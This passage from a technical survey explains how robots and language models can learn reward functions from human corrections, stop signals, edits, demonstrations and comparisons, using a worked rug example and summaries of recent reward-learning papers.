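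All these methods also treat successive pushes as independent. Suppose a person pushes the robot off the rug, the robot starts to return to its line as in route D, and the person pushes it out again so that it completes route B. If the learner counts D over A and then B over D as separate choices, it assigns w = 4 a probability of 0.70. A single firm push to B would have given 0.54, although the person wanted the same route in both cases. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier work for this assumption and argues that a learner should interpret connected corrections together.

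### Switching the robot off

A stop signal has a simpler choice set, because the person either presses the switch or does nothing. Jeon and colleagues took this model from the 2017 off-switch game, in which the robot has a single action, and extended it to longer tasks, where "off" means standing still until time runs out.

To use this in the rug example, the learner needs a number it could previously ignore. Routes A, B and C all reach the door, so the value of getting there cancels whenever we compare them. A stopped robot never arrives. Suppose the door is worth 10, standing still costs nothing, and the person switches the robot off after its first step on route A:

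> reward of stopping = −1 − w
>
> reward of carrying on = 10 − 4 − 3w = 6 − 3w

A person who never errs stops the robot only if w is at least 3.5. At β = 1, the learner's probabilities for the three values become 0.001, 0.02 and 0.97. If the door were worth only 3, they would be 0.20, 0.39 and 0.41, because stopping would be reasonable for almost anyone. A stop signal is therefore strong evidence only if the learner knows what the person gave up by stopping the robot. The signal also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

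Ghosal and colleagues model the same act differently. They assume that the person sees the planned trajectory and chooses the moment t at which it should end:

> P(t) ∝ exp(β · reward of the first t steps)

The options now include stopping the robot before it moves. For the same stop after one step, with the door worth 10, the two models give:

| The person chose between | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 4 |
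|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping now and carrying on | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| All possible stopping times | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Someone with w = 4 who had seen the plan would have stopped the robot before it touched the rug, so under the second model the late stop is evidence that the person minds less. If the person never errs, no value of w explains the stop, because stopping one step earlier would always have been better.

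The second model suits someone who reviews a plan on a screen. The two-option model is right for someone who looks up and finds the robot already on the rug, and the second model would badly underestimate how much that person cares. Larian and colleagues still use the two-option model in their 2026 analysis. The steps before the stop are the same under both options and cancel, so each stop is evidence only about the rest of that trajectory.

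### When nobody intervenes

When a person can intervene, doing nothing is also feedback. Suppose the robot follows route A to the door, and the person could have pushed it onto B but didn't. The learner's beliefs become 0.76, 0.23 and 0.002, as if the person had compared the two routes and picked A.

This is reasonable only if the person was watching. Someone in another room stays silent whatever the robot does, so their silence should leave the beliefs at one-third each. If the learner assigns a 50 percent probability to the person having watched, the beliefs become 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24.

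Repeated silence is more dangerous. Suppose the robot crosses the rug ten times and nobody objects. If the learner assumes an independent 50 percent chance that the person was watching each crossing, its belief in w = 0 rises to 0.98. But the person may have been away all day. If the learner instead assumes a 50 percent chance that they saw all ten crossings and a 50 percent chance that they saw none, its belief in w = 0 is only 0.39. The learner should model attention as persisting between crossings, or check for it directly, for example with a camera that detects whether anyone is in the room.

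The effort of correcting the robot also affects what can be inferred from silence, even when the person is watching. If getting up to push the robot is as undesirable to the person as three extra steps, then silence during one crossing gives beliefs of 0.52, 0.46 and 0.02. Silence still counts heavily against w = 4, but a person with w = 1.5 would usually let the robot cross the rug. Bajcsy and colleagues include a penalty for effort in their reward function, but it drops out of their update rule, which runs only when someone pushes.

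The opposite mistake is to treat an accidental push as a correction. *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), a later article on learning from pushes, says only that physical contact is "often intentional". A robot that learns from every push will sometimes learn from someone who was just reaching past its arm.

### Editing a model's text

People also correct language models by editing a draft before they use it. The edited text is already a complete response, so the learner doesn't have to infer one from the correction (the grounding is the identity). This avoids the hardest part of interpreting a push, although the learner still has to choose how to interpret the edit.

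*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from a user's edits to a model's draft. The edited text can serve as a demonstration for the model to imitate, or as the winner of a comparison with the draft. The number of changes can also serve as a rating of the draft, with more changes meaning a lower rating.

Treating edited text as a demonstration works if people edit until they are satisfied. If they fix only the worst faults, the model learns to write half-corrected text. Misra and colleagues' bound on the model's error therefore contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. This term is larger when users are less likely to reach the best version in one edit.

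Treating a correction as a comparison involves no such term, but it requires an assumption about how people edit. The odds that a user changes draft 1 into draft 2, rather than the reverse, must equal the probability that an ideal model would write draft 2 divided by the probability that it would write draft 1. The edits then follow the Bradley–Terry model. A user who readily cuts unnecessary sentences but never adds missing ones would violate this assumption.

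Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings with a language model playing the user. It had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. A "strong" user edited the draft to meet all of them and a "weak" user only a random few. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 examples, each model wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The scores are the amount of editing these texts needed relative to their length, averaged over three runs, so lower is better:

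| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitating the edits helped a lot when the user was thorough and hardly at all otherwise, as the theory predicts. Training on comparisons worked better for emails, but comparisons from the thorough user made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, which may have contributed to the worse summaries even though the researchers cut off the repeated text. Combining the readings of the edits worked far better for summaries but not for emails. Real users may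 edit less predictably than a language model following a list.

A large edit changes many things at once, so comparing the text before and after doesn't show which change mattered. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) ask people to mark the passages they like or dislike and explain why. The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each rewrite gives a comparison between two texts that differ in one place. They report that this works better than ordinary comparisons or a single complete rewrite. The method requires the model's rewrite to fix the fault, because the person supplies the complaint but not the new wording.

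Silence is also a problem here, because users often leave a draft unedited. They may have been in a hurry or never read it. The draft gets a perfect score under the cost reading, and the model learns to imitate it under the demonstration reading. Under the comparison reading, the learner compares the draft with itself. Each side of that comparison is preferred with probability one half under every reward function, so the learner gets no information from it. The comparison reading is the safest of the three when the learner can't tell whether anyone read the draft.

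## How much each kind of feedback reveals

Treating an edit as a single comparison protects the learner partly because one comparison rules out few reward functions. We can measure how much information other kinds of feedback carry by how much each piece shrinks the set of feasible reward functions.

In the rug example, suppose w can be any number from 0 upwards and the person never errs. A demonstration of B then shows that w lies between 1 and 2. The learner would need two comparisons, B over A and B over C, to find this out. A demonstration of C shows that w is at least 2, and the single comparison of C over B shows the same. The demonstration also implies that C is better than A, but this already follows from the preference for C over B.

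If people make mistakes, the extra alternative, A, becomes useful again. With the three candidate values and β = 1, the probabilities of w = 0, 1.5 and 4 are 0.01, 0.26 and 0.73 after a demonstration of C, and 0.09, 0.27 and 0.64 after a comparison favoring C over B. The demonstration is stronger evidence against w = 0 because someone who didn't mind the rug would have walked four extra steps by choosing C over A.

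The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, so at best it halves the set of feasible rewards. Ten ideal comparisons could shrink that set by a factor of 1,024. A demonstration chosen from n options can carry up to log₂ n bits. The 35-step grid allows 8^35 sequences of moves, so a demonstration there could carry up to 105 bits. Real demonstrations carry far less, because almost all of those sequences wander aimlessly and no plausible reward function would favour them.

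### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested which kind of feedback a learner should ask for, using a simulated person who never makes mistakes. Each world was a 25-by-25 grid of coloured squares, and the reward depended on how much red, green and blue the path crossed. The learner could ask about four grids, each with ten start-goal pairs, and the researchers tested it on four others. It made ten requests, each time choosing the one expected to leave the fewest feasible rewards. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

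Demonstrations eliminated many reward functions at first and then almost none. Comparisons eliminated them more slowly but eventually eliminated more. A learner that could ask for both had lower regret than one with only demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than one with only comparisons. Its best requests were demonstrations early on and comparisons later. The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by their average result and comparisons by the less helpful of the two possible answers.

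Researchers were training reward models on demonstrations and then comparisons before anyone had tested that order. Borja Ibarz and colleagues did so for Atari games in 2018, and *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) did so for robots. Both fixed the order by hand, and Jeon and colleagues present their result as support for that choice.

Demonstrations stop helping because they reveal only the person's favourite. Someone with w = 1.5 who never errs will demonstrate B every time, so the learner can conclude only that w is between 1 and 2. If it asks them to compare A with C, the two routes they never take, they will pick C, which shows that w is at least 4/3. This could matter in another room, where a five-step detour avoids four rug cells and is better for any w above 1.25. The demonstrations alone would leave the learner unsure whether to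 take the detour, but the comparison shows that it should.

A demonstration in that other room would also settle it. Demonstrations ran out in this experiment partly because the learner had only 40 start-goal pairs to ask about. Starting with demonstrations also assumes a competent demonstrator. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be the better start when people are unreliable.

### From five pieces of feedback to unlimited feedback

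Larian and colleagues extended the comparison to corrections and stop signals. Their perfect teacher gave between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback, all of one kind, in a small grid with two types of square. With only two weights to learn, the feasible rewards form a wedge of a disc, so the researchers could measure the share of the disc that remained. They repeated this 100 times for each amount of feedback.

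A single demonstration left only a narrow range of reward functions that fit the feedback. Comparisons left a wide range at first and narrowed it steadily. Additional corrections and stop signals soon became unhelpful because they mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown. Stop signals left the most ambiguity.

Larian and colleagues calculated that comparisons would leave the smallest region if feedback were unlimited. They describe a crossover in their results, but demonstrations left the smallest measured region at every budget, and comparisons came close only at budgets of 15 or more. Their comparisons were random, whereas Jeon and colleagues' learner chose its questions carefully, which probably explains why comparisons overtook demonstrations sooner in Jeon and colleagues' study.

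The case for comparisons in the long run therefore rests on three propositions, one for each rival kind of feedback. The proofs are short. For a teacher who never errs, every demonstration, correction or stop signal ranks some trajectory above another, and a comparison could have asked about the same pair. So a reward function that agrees with every possible comparison also agrees with all the other feedback. Comparisons can also rank pairs that the other kinds leave out:

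- A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above others from the same starting point, but doesn't rank those others against each other.
- A correction ranks two trajectories from the same starting point, and neither has to be the best.
- A stop signal ranks a shortened trajectory above the full one, so it concerns only what the robot would have met along that path.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this argument in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, because no amount of that data can distinguish them. If one kind of data can be computed from another, it can't distinguish any reward functions that the other can't. For example, if a person makes no mistakes, the route they demonstrate can be read off their complete ranking of routes, so the ranking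 is at least as informative as the demonstration.

Comparisons aren't always more informative than demonstrations. For example, someone with w = 4 demonstrates C, which shows that w is at least 2, and their answers to the other comparisons add nothing. Larian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some comparison has an answer the other feedback doesn't already imply. That assumption is nearly the conclusion they want to prove. The advantage they find for comparisons over corrections also disappears if every trajectory has the same starting point.

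Comparing trajectories with different starts can mislead the learner. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking directly to the door from the far corner, and the other shows a robot beside the door taking a short but clumsy path. The clumsy path may have the higher total reward because it's shorter, but someone who judges by regret, as Knox and colleagues found people tend to do, would prefer the direct one. So the learner is likely to misread some of the comparisons that give this kind of feedback its theoretical advantage.

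### Mistakes and chance

The ranking of the four kinds also depends on the teacher being perfect. Suppose the person follows the exponential rule with β = 1, and the learner knows this. After many demonstrations, it can compare how often the person takes B and how often they take C:

> ln(P(B) / P(C)) = r(B) − r(C) = 2 − w

Someone with w = 1.5 takes B about 51 percent of the time and C about 31 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.5, which implies that w is exactly 1.5. Demonstrations from someone who always chose the best route could only show that w is between 1 and 2, however many there were. Mistakes slow the learner down, but their frequency shows how strongly the person prefers one route to another. With unlimited demonstrations from this person, comparisons would add no information about w. This result depends on the exponential rule being right and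 on the learner knowing both β and the choice set.

The propositions also treat a demonstration as a choice among complete trajectories, which suits the deterministic worlds in Larian and colleagues' experiments. But when the gamble gives even odds of a prize or −10, someone who chooses perfectly will take it for a prize of 11 and decline it for a prize of 9. Their demonstration therefore distinguishes the two prizes, which unlimited comparisons of finished trajectories by total reward can't do.

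But when outcomes depend on chance, demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards with the same average. In the earlier gamble, accepting gave +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, an average of −8. Rewards of +1 and −9 have the same average, so everyone would behave identically under either pair. If the odds were later reversed, accepting would be worth an average of +8 with the first pair and 0 with the second. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for changes to a reward function that preserve these averages, where S′ stands for the next state.

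Skalse and colleagues also point out that some ambiguity is harmless. For instance, the bonuses that cancel along a trajectory, written earlier as Φ, never change which policies are best as long as the discount is right, so a learner that only needs a good policy can ignore them. They judge a source of data by whether all the reward functions consistent with it would give the same result in the intended use. By that standard, the feedback that leaves the fewest possible reward functions isn't necessarily the most useful.

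### What one room cannot show

A learned reward is often intended for use in new surroundings, and more feedback from the original place may not be enough for that. Suppose the person also minds the robot passing in front of the television, with a penalty v each time. In this room, avoiding one more rug cell always means passing the television one more time, so the learner can learn about w − v but can't separate the two penalties. In a room with a rug and no television, it needs to know w itself.

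Larian and colleagues prove this for linear rewards and any mixture of the four kinds of feedback. They collect every difference in features between two trajectories that are possible in the first environment. If a second environment offers a difference that no combination of these can reproduce, there is a direction u, perpendicular to all the differences in the first, that affects a choice in the second. Then

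> (weights + εu) · (feature difference) = weights · (feature difference)

for every pair of trajectories in the first environment, whatever the size of ε. Feedback there can't reveal ε, but a large enough ε reverses a preference in the second environment. In the television example, u raises both penalties by the same amount.

To see how much the layout matters, the researchers generated 200 grids of two by three squares and worked out what all the best demonstrations in each would reveal about the reward. In some layouts, the demonstrations determined the reward almost completely. In others, they left a wide range of rewards possible, typically because most of the squares were of the same type and the best routes crossed similar features.

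The HSCOT algorithm chooses environments before feedback. It first lists every inequality that feedback could provide across the training environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it has covered the list. It chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

The researchers tested it on two sets of 50 small worlds, one of plain six-by-six grids and one with lava, and repeated everything ten times. They held back ten worlds from each set and measured how much reward the learned behaviour lost there compared with the best possible. In the plain grids, HSCOT's choices led to zero loss with every kind of feedback, and in the lava worlds the loss was close to zero. The same amount of feedback spread at random left a clear loss in both. HSCOT also needed fewer environments, averaged here over the two sets:

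| Feedback | Environments used by HSCOT | Environments used by random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Comparisons | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Stop signals | 8.9 | 11.0 |

The kind of feedback mattered much less once the teacher chose each piece well. Stop signals were still the weakest kind. In one set of 50 lava worlds that the paper maps in detail, they left an average loss of 0.188, while the other kinds left none.

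With random selection, though, stop signals beat comparisons in the lava worlds. Lava had by far the largest weight, and the stops tended to come just before the robot entered it. Two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons were about something trivial. A person who stops a robot decides what the feedback is about by choosing when to stop it. In a comparison, the learner decides this and may choose something unimportant.

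HSCOT can't fix this for a learner on its own, because it is an algorithm for a teacher who already knows the true reward. The results also come from small worlds with linear rewards and error-free feedback. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback and continuous tasks to future work.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers larger tasks and uses neural networks as reward models. Six of its ten environments involve simulated bodies that walk, run, hop or swim, one has a robot arm, and three are driving tasks. Programs trained on the true reward supplied the feedback, usually 10,000 pieces of each kind. Besides ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, the paper includes two kinds of description, in which the simulated person either scores a group of similar states and actions or says which of two such groups is better.

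When the feedback was free of errors, agents trained on some kinds of it matched the expert programs in three environments. In others, such as the swimming task, agents did much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked better for swimming. The success of descriptions is not very surprising, because each one gives the average true reward for a small region of the task, which few people could provide.

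The researchers then added errors to the feedback. Descriptions held up well. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on demonstrations, which had a lower correlation from the start. Moderate error sometimes improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections. These results are little help in judging which kind of feedback best survives human error, because the researchers added errors to each kind in a different way. For demonstrations, they added random noise to the recorded states and actions, which doesn't resemble the mistakes a clumsy demonstrator makes.

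To train on demonstrations, the paper treats each one as preferred to a clip of random behaviour. The researchers therefore filled in the choice set by hand, with an alternative that nobody would pick. Suppose the learner in the rug example compares route B with a random walk of 30 steps that crosses ten rug cells. B is better by 24 + 9w, so at β = 1 all three values of w make the person's choice practically certain, and the learner's beliefs stay at one-third each. The learner can learn from this comparison that purposeful movement is better than wandering, but nothing about how much the person minds the rug.

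That may be enough for tasks like walking. The humanoid came close to expert performance with rewards learned from demonstrations, although those rewards correlated poorly with the true reward. In general, this correlation only weakly predicted performance. In the paper's experiments, random alternatives also worked better than other imperfect behaviour, perhaps because some of the imperfect clips were nearly as good as the demonstrations. A learner that has to weigh competing wishes would need closer alternatives, which carry the risk of choosing the wrong ones.

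The paper's demonstrations and corrections use the same expert clips. A correction pairs a clip with the weaker attempt it replaced, and a demonstration pairs it with random behaviour. Any difference between the two in these experiments therefore comes from the assumed alternative to the expert's clip.

### What an answer costs

All these experiments count pieces of feedback as though each took the same effort. A reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper objected to this, noting that driving is easier to demonstrate than to judge, while flying a helicopter is easier to judge. Jeon and colleagues reply in the published version that a learner can account for the difference by choosing the request that yields the most information for the person's time or effort.

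In the rug example at β = 1, a demonstration carries 0.68 bits on average and a comparison of A with C carries 0.63. If the demonstration takes at least 10 percent longer, the comparison gives more information per minute. At β = 3 the figures are 1.25 and 0.74, so the demonstration gives more information per minute unless it takes more than about 1.7 times as long.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe comparisons as low-effort feedback, because the robot produces the options and the person only has to pick one. They call demonstrating cognitively demanding, because the person has to produce the behaviour while attending to everything that matters at once.

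But comparisons can take more time and effort than they appear to. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports a user study of the 2019 method, which collects demonstrations first and then comparisons. Participants steered a robot with a keyboard. They thought the combined method produced a better robot than demonstrations alone, and they preferred to use it. But they didn't rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the steering. The robot took about 45 seconds to compute each question, and several people complained about the wait. One also found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

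Comparisons reveal less per minute of a person's time as tasks get longer. To compare two complete ten-minute trajectories, a person has to watch for up to twenty minutes, and their answer carries at most one bit of information. Short clips save time, but the learning algorithm then has to account for whether the person is judging what happens in the clip or what is likely to happen after it.

### Combining kinds of feedback

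If a demonstration and a comparison rule out different reward functions, the learner gains by using both. Jeon and colleagues give an example that starts with a designer writing a reward by hand. The designer chooses weights for a robot arm's efficiency and its distances from a person and a table, and the arm moves well in two training environments. The learner treats the designer's choice of weights as another reward-rational choice. The choice set contains all the reward functions the designer could have written, and the grounding maps each one to the behaviour it produces in training.

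Many other weights would have produced the same behaviour there, and some of them make the arm move badly in two new environments. The designer then improves one of the arm's trajectories, which rules out weights that sacrifice too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one more comparison, all the remaining weights give the right motion in all four environments. The example is constructed and has no human participants, but it shows how a hand-written reward can be useful evidence even when it doesn't settle which weights are right.

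Mehta and Losey tested demonstrations followed by comparisons on 500 simulated users, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. The robot learned more from both together than from the demonstration alone. As with corrections, the rival method, from 2019, performed poorly only when it lacked a relevant feature. In that case it got worse with more comparisons, because it interpreted every answer in terms of the two features it did have. Adding a second kind of data therefore doesn't fix a reward function that can't represent what the person wants.

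A mistaken demonstration can also increase the number of comparisons the learner needs afterwards. Suppose a person with w = 4 is concentrating on speed and demonstrates A without noticing the rug. The probability the learner assigns to w = 4 drops to 0.0003. The person would then have to prefer C to B eight times in a row before the learner favoured w = 4, whereas one such answer would have been enough if the learner had ignored the demonstration.

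Merker and colleagues address this with a learner that infers which features the person was attending to from how the features vary across the demonstrations. It keeps its estimated weights for those features. For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible, and for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, it assumes a weight near zero. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so a learner that chooses the most informative question will ask about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* had instead requested more demonstrations from a person who had already found them difficult to give.

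The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. It then assumes that the answer depends only on those features, by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient and setting the coefficients of the unnamed features to zero. In simulations with few questions, correcting the starting beliefs improved on the standard way of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8 percent. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped people teach the right reward, and they helped more together. The assumption about attention could still mislead the learner. If someone ignores the instruction and picks a trajectory because it stays away from the laptop, the learner will attribute the choice to the features the robot named.

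Averaging separately trained reward models is a cruder way to combine feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tried it with all six kinds. The average matched the best single kind in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combinations of two or three kinds often did better than any of those kinds alone, as long as they excluded corrections, which had done worst on their own. Averaging lets a poor reward model influence every decision. Multiplying probabilities, as Jeon and colleagues propose, gives less weight to feedback that fits many reward functions equally well, but it requires a sound model of each kind of feedback.

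### Why the person chose that kind

When people can choose how to respond, their choice is itself feedback. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice, and model it with the same rule as everything else:

> P(kind i) ∝ exp(β₀ × the average reward the person could expect from using kind i)

The coefficient β₀ measures how well people choose between kinds of feedback. It is separate from the β for each kind, because someone may know that a push is the right response and still push badly.

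Suppose again that the robot has taken its first step along route A, reaching the door is worth 10, and the person switches the robot off. When the only alternative was to let it carry on, the learner's belief in w = 4 rose to 0.97. Now suppose the person could also have pushed the robot onto route B. In the simplest version, they choose among all three options at once with β = 1, and the beliefs become 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54. Pushing is five units better than stopping for every value of w, so choosing one over the other reveals nothing about the rug, and a push onto B would have produced the same beliefs.

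In other situations the meta-choice adds information. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, where the person could correct the robot or switch it off. If every possible correction led through lava, a sensible person switched the robot off, and a learner that considered the meta-choice became more certain that lava was bad. If a safe correction existed, the person used it, and the same learner inferred that the person wanted the robot to reach the goal. In both cases this learner had lower regret than one that used only the feedback itself, and its advantage grew with β₀.

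A learner that draws conclusions from which kind of feedback a person gives has to be right that the person chose it deliberately. Jeon and colleagues also simulated people who picked a kind of feedback at random, and a learner that treated those picks as informative ended up with badly wrong beliefs and high regret. If people chose at least moderately well, the exact value of β₀ hardly mattered. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption that the choice is informative for anyone who seems to choose poorly.

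The same caution applies if an option wasn't available. Someone across the room with a remote switch can't push the robot, so the learner should return to 0.97 for w = 4. A person may also press the switch just because it's easier than getting up. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model, which would require estimating how much each kind of feedback takes.

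## Demonstrations and preferences in training language models

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers use two kinds of human data to turn it into an assistant. First, people write answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then people compare pairs of answers, usually written by the model. Developers can fit a reward model to these comparisons and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

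A written answer is a demonstration, but SFT doesn't interpret it as a choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the SFT loss as

> loss = average of −ln π(y | x) over the written answers

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training ends when the model writes each answer as often as people do.

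This formula contains no reward and no choice set. Someone who writes a short answer may prefer short answers or may be in a hurry, and SFT copies the answer either way. SFT therefore can't make the mistake of the learner that inferred its demonstrator had rejected route C. But it doesn't produce anything that can score a new answer, just as a robot that had only memorised route B couldn't use it in the next room.

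### A reward from the same answers

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same written answers and assumes that people wrote them because they have high reward. If this works, developers need fewer comparisons, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as noisy and expensive to collect. The usual model of the writer is

> P(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Σ π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(β · r(x, y′)), where the sum runs over every possible text y′

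This is the choice rule with one addition. The reference model π_ref, often the SFT model, gives each text a starting weight, so that gibberish stays unlikely. (Papers on language models usually write β for what is 1/β here.)

For a demonstration, the choice set is every possible text, and the grounding is the identity, which maps each text to itself. Zeng and colleagues give the Llama 3 model's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens. That allows about 5 × 10^510 texts of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to sum over.

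The learner can manage without the sum, because it only needs to know how a small change to the reward function would affect the probability of the written answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive this:

> change in ln P(y | x) = β × (change in r(x, y) − average change in r(x, y′) over answers y′ drawn from P)

The answers y′ are sampled from the best policy for the current reward, a policy the learner can approximate by training a language model on that reward. The learner then raises the reward of the written answers and lowers the reward of the samples, which stand in for all the texts the writer supposedly passed over. Once the samples match the written answers overall, the two terms cancel and the reward stops changing.

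### One round of the algorithm

Zeng and colleagues describe a practical version. It starts from an SFT model and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt x, take the written answer y and have the current model write another answer, y′.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the loss −ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).
3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
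4. Return to step 1 with the new language model.

Step 2 uses the same loss that developers use for human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The written answer always counts as the winner, although nobody compared it with the sample.

Suppose people include an explanation in 80 percent of their answers and the model includes one in 20 percent. In 64 percent of pairs, only the person's answer has an explanation, and in 4 percent only the model's does. In the remaining pairs, both answers have an explanation or neither does, so these pairs don't affect the result. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.64 / 0.68, which makes the reward for explained answers 2.77 higher than for unexplained ones. At β = 1, step 3 multiplies the odds of an explanation by exp(2.77) = 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so the model then includes an explanation in 80 percent of its answers, as people do.

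In the next round, the written answers and the samples are equally likely to include the explanation. A reward model fitted from scratch to these pairs would give answers with and without an explanation the same score, and the penalty in step 3 would pull the language model back to 20 percent. Developers can avoid this by changing the reward model only slightly in each round or by keeping older samples in its training data.

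The learned reward also depends on the model that supplied the samples. If that model had explained 95 percent of its answers, the same calculation would favour unexplained answers by 1.56, even though people usually explain theirs. The reward corrects one model's outputs, so it could be misleading if developers used it to train a different one.

SFT would have reached 80 percent too. If the reward function is flexible enough, the two methods have the same target, and any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning has to come from how it reaches that target. Zeng and colleagues argue that a model trained only to copy makes small errors that lead it into unfamiliar text, where it makes more. Inverse reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, which should help it recover from these errors. But they also cite recent work showing that a policy that exactly minimises the SFT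 loss doesn't get worse on longer tasks, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

### The versions of 2024

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which combines steps 2 and 3. In place of a separate reward, it uses how much more likely the new model is to write an answer than the model from the round before:

> r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

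The paper proves that training converges only when the model's answers match the human ones, which limits how good the model can become. In the same year, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recovered a reward from a fixed set of written answers. According to Zeng and colleagues, the method performed well and kept the model's answers diverse, even without new samples.

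Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with their four-step algorithm, starting from a model already trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. On a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions, the starting model scored 5.37. SPIN raised this to 6.16 after one round, but the score fell to 3.29 after two. The four-step algorithm reached 6.33 and then 6.60. Zeng had also helped propose this kind of reward learning in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), so this comparison isn't an independent test.

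*SPACE* (2025) attributes SPIN's instability to its loss, which depends only on the gap between the written answer and the sample. According to the paper, this gap closes as the samples improve, and the loss becomes a constant that any model would minimise. Strictly, this happens only when the sample and the written answer are identical. If they are different texts of the same quality, the loss still discourages the model from favouring either. *SPACE* avoids the problem by scoring written answers and samples separately.

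### Learning to reason from answers alone

Demonstrations for a reasoning task often contain only the final answer. A model that reasons before answering could reach that answer through countless chains of reasoning, and applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT) properly would require adding up the probabilities of them all. In tasks such as mathematics, developers can instead use a program called a verifier to check the answer, but most writing can't be checked this way.

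Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, learns a reward for the final answer and leaves the model to develop its own reasoning. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then gives an answer. The critic sees this answer and the expert's, unlabelled, and must identify the expert's. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and the policy gets 1 if the critic is wrong. The critic may also declare a tie, which gives both a smaller reward. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values the researchers tried, it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure which answer is the expert's.

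The researchers tested RARO on combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), on general mathematics (DeepMath) and on writing poems. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to an expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
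| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, with the model's samples as the rejected answers | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer more probable | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO came close to training with the verifier on Countdown, where a critic can easily check a sum. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, it was 8.7 points behind. Its lead over SFT comes partly from the different training targets, since the SFT models learned to give the answer directly. But models trained on explanations the base model had written for the expert answers also did worse than RARO, scoring 48.6 percent on DeepMath.

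Accuracy on a smaller DeepMath model fell from 41.3 percent to 36.9 percent without side-by-side comparison, and to 35.4 percent without a store of old answers for the critic. Removing the tie option, which Cai and colleagues call crucial, lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.9 points on each figure.

### A reward that people can read

The critic's reward is hard to inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier on these features and their combinations to tell demonstrations from the language model's samples. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. As the language model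 changes, PARED refits the classifier on a mixture of old and recent samples.

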